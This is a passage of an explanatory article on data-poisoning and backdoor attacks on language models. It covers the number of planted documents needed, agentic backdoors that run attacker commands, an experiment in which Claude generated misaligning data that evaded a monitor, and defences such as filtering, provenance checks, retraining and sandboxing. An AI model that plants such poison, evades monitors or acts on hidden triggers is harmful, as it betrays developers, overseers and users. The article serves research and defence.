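Backdoors also weaken the protection that clean data gave the threshold learner. Suppose a linear model has a separate input that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient for a weight is the error times the input, so clean examples, whose trigger input is 0, don't change the trigger's weight, no matter how many there are. Real networks don't reserve an input for the trigger, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the number of planted examples might matter more than their share of the training data.

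### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on language models trained from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models were trained on more text.

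| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double these amounts, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. They measured success by how much the trigger increased perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 means noticeably worse text. By the end of training, 250 documents had produced an increase of more than 200 in models of every size, while the attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

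The number of planted examples needed was about the same for a model that saw over 20 times as much clean data. Further tests used a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German, on a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. Success again depended mostly on how many planted examples the model had seen, when these made up anywhere from 0.1% to 5% of the data. Packing many planted examples into one batch made each of them less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on planted data, and a crowded batch uses up many examples in one step.

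The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a finished language model into an assistant. The planted examples taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success rate.

The paper doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is easy to learn. Souly and colleagues also report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later training into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviors, such as writing insecure code. It adds that attackers were already limited mainly by getting text into a training set at all, since someone who could guarantee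 the inclusion of one web page could always make that page longer.

### How general is the count?

Experiments in 2026 support the importance of the number of planted examples, but 250 were not enough. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times to make hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, so this is a weaker test of whether adding clean data dilutes the effect.

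In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor meant to cause a more dangerous behavior, running a command of the attacker's choosing. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, some of them planted, and then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. When planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts containing one type of trigger. An agent with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of data, did so on 13.1%.

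These backdoors survived the later training, but 0.1% of that corpus is around 500,000 documents. With another type of trigger, cutting the number to 2,500 lowered the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%, in one training run for each amount. The attacker evidently needs far more documents for this behavior than for gibberish, and nobody can predict the number in advance. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent pattern across models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was the easiest to teach to stop refusing requests, but a text-misclassification backdoor that worked nearly every time on smaller models mostly failed on it.

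One attack does seem to depend on the share of planted examples. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on text that gave them a favorable view of a subject, such as Stalin or the United Kingdom, without mentioning it. A mixture of 2,000 planted and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, and both were 40% planted. This isn't conclusive, because 2,000 planted examples might already have been more than enough. A stricter test would keep the number of planted examples fixed and vary the amount of clean data. But a dependence on share would make sense, as a reader pointed out in reply, because the attack shifts the model's opinions generally. Ordinary examples therefore counteract it, as they do in the threshold learner, but they don't counteract an attack that uses a rare trigger phrase.

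*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a mathematical reason why planting a small share of the training data can work. In its model, the attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of one class. As π shrinks, the strength needed grows as π^(−1/2) if the learner can use only a fixed set of features, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can develop a new feature that detects the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, the planted share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, so the largest would need a trigger 4.7 times as strong under the first rule and 2.2 times as strong under the second. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout, so the second rule comes closer to their result but does not fully explain it.

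### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) built on an earlier finding that a model trained on another model's output can pick up traits unrelated to the output's content. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Another copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the combined lists answered in German to 72.0% of prompts mentioning Michael and to none of the others.

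Training on the planted lists alone for as many steps still produced no German, so extra training time wasn't the cause. The effect also appeared in three quite different settings. The table gives the rate of the unwanted behavior when the trigger was present.

| Planted examples | Behavior measured | Planted data alone | With matching clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to answer in German | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
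| Bird names no longer in use, from an 1838 book | Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat a grading test, with a prompt asking for this | Broadly misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labeled 7 | Reading patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The misalignment result is the smallest, and the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. But every training set in that test had 970 examples, so the model trained on the mixture, which gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time, saw only a fifth as many planted examples as the model that gave them 6.7% of the time.

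The clean data has to resemble the planted data. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to zero. For the digit classifier, adding correctly labeled digits of the other classes lowered the rate to 6.2%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the planted data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so the data don't show which of them goes with German. Training links German mostly to the task, which takes up more of the input but is absent from ordinary questions. Clean lists contain the task without German, which makes the trigger the better explanation. In the linear model, clean examples lower the task's weight but still don't change the trigger's weight directly. The lower task weight leaves a larger error on the planted examples, and training on those examples raises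 the trigger's weight to reduce that error.

They summarize this in a simple regression model, in which the trained model shows a fraction

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

of the trait when it sees the trigger. Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the planted one. The constants a and c measure the model's resistance to associating the trait with the task and the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 planted examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With only 100 planted examples, L never gets above 6%, however much clean data there is.

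Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72.0% isn't evidence for the model. The model also doesn't explain why 50,000 planted lists taught another language model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer in German with no clean data at all. The experiments covered only the digit classifier and the fine-tuning of two small language models. Still, they show that someone who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could find nothing wrong.

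### Filtering

A defender can inspect the data after the attacker has planted it, which is why Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". The defender loses this advantage if the attacker can practice against the inspection.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to produce training examples that would misalign a small research model but still get past a monitor resembling the ones Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude had access to the monitor throughout. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by placing the misaligned behavior in fiction and role-play. In the notation above, S(D) was whatever the monitor accepted, and Claude carried out the outer search.

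This is an adaptive attack on one defense, and the researchers deliberately made the test one-sided. An outsider wouldn't normally have the monitor to practice on. Anthropic also uses other defenses, and nobody deployed the resulting models. But the result shows that data can pass a monitor and still cause the harm the monitor is meant to prevent.

To give the defender an advantage, Draganov and colleagues told a language model what the attack was, which subject it favored and how the bias might show. The model then checked every training example three times, and they discarded any example it flagged even once. In a separate test, they had the model reword every answer. The attack still worked against each defense, so the bias wasn't confined to obviously suspicious examples or to particular wording.

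Filters may still stop cruder attacks. Souly and colleagues' models resisted 100 planted documents but not 250, so removing 60% of the 250 would probably have been enough. False alarms also do less harm here than when accusing people, because a trainer with over a hundred million documents can do without a million good ones. But an attacker who expects to lose 60% can plant 625 so that 250 remain, and one who finds a document that passes the filter can make many more like it. For this reason, Hu and colleagues think a filter would have to catch almost everything.

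Other methods look at how examples affect training instead of judging their content. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) estimates each example's influence on the model before and after reversing the sentiment of its text, then compares the two estimates, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. *RPP* (2026) guarantees that it will detect planted examples only if the trigger is larger than a certain size, and argues that smaller triggers seldom work anyway. Size here means the amount of change to numerical inputs such as pixels, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to a phrase.

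*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses a backdoor to find the planted examples that create it. Networks usually learn planted examples more easily than clean ones, so the examples with the lowest loss after training are mostly planted. Some clean examples have equally low losses, so a loss cut-off can't separate the two. The defender therefore trains a second model on the suspicious examples to give it a strong backdoor, then uses that model to find the remaining planted examples. The method depends on a higher concentration of planted examples producing a stronger backdoor. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a higher concentration made the backdoor disappear, so the method might fail on data like theirs.

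### Checking where data came from

A trainer can also favor data from known sources, which works well against an attacker who depends on anonymous web pages and doesn't require recognizing the poison. But reputable sources can contain planted text too. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that trainers take from Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set. The 0.27% share is well above the 0.1% in Hu and colleagues' main experiment.

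Records of origin also help after an attack, because a trainer who finds one planted document can remove everything from the same source. But these records can also create a trigger. Clarke and colleagues warn that if each source has its own template or tag, a model could learn to connect a bad trait with that tag. They suggest removing or standardizing the templates and tags before mixing the data, but haven't tested this.

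### Retraining

If the trainer can identify the planted data, retraining without it completely removes its effect, though for a large language model this means paying for pretraining twice. Removing the point at 11 returns the threshold to exactly 5. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* ends with such retraining, and *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) likewise selects a clean part of the dataset to train on.

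Further training on clean data takes fewer resources but doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. The language-switching backdoor faded only slowly over at least 1,700 additional steps. The BadNets backdoor survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the network for a different task, where the trigger still lowered accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points. Hu and colleagues' backdoors persisted through three further stages of clean training. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it.

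A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can train the model on inputs that contain it, paired with the right responses. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) suggests that finding the trigger need not take much more data than planting the backdoor. The paper tested backdoors that activate only when every phrase in a set of up to ten appears. A defender typically needed about as many labeled examples to learn the rule as the attacker had used to plant it, or roughly three times as many. But the defender first has to get examples labeled by whether they set off the backdoor, which is difficult without knowing that one exists.

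Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, for example by confining the agent to a sandbox or asking a person to approve risky commands. The backdoor does no harm until the agent issues a command, and the defender can block that command without knowing what triggered it.
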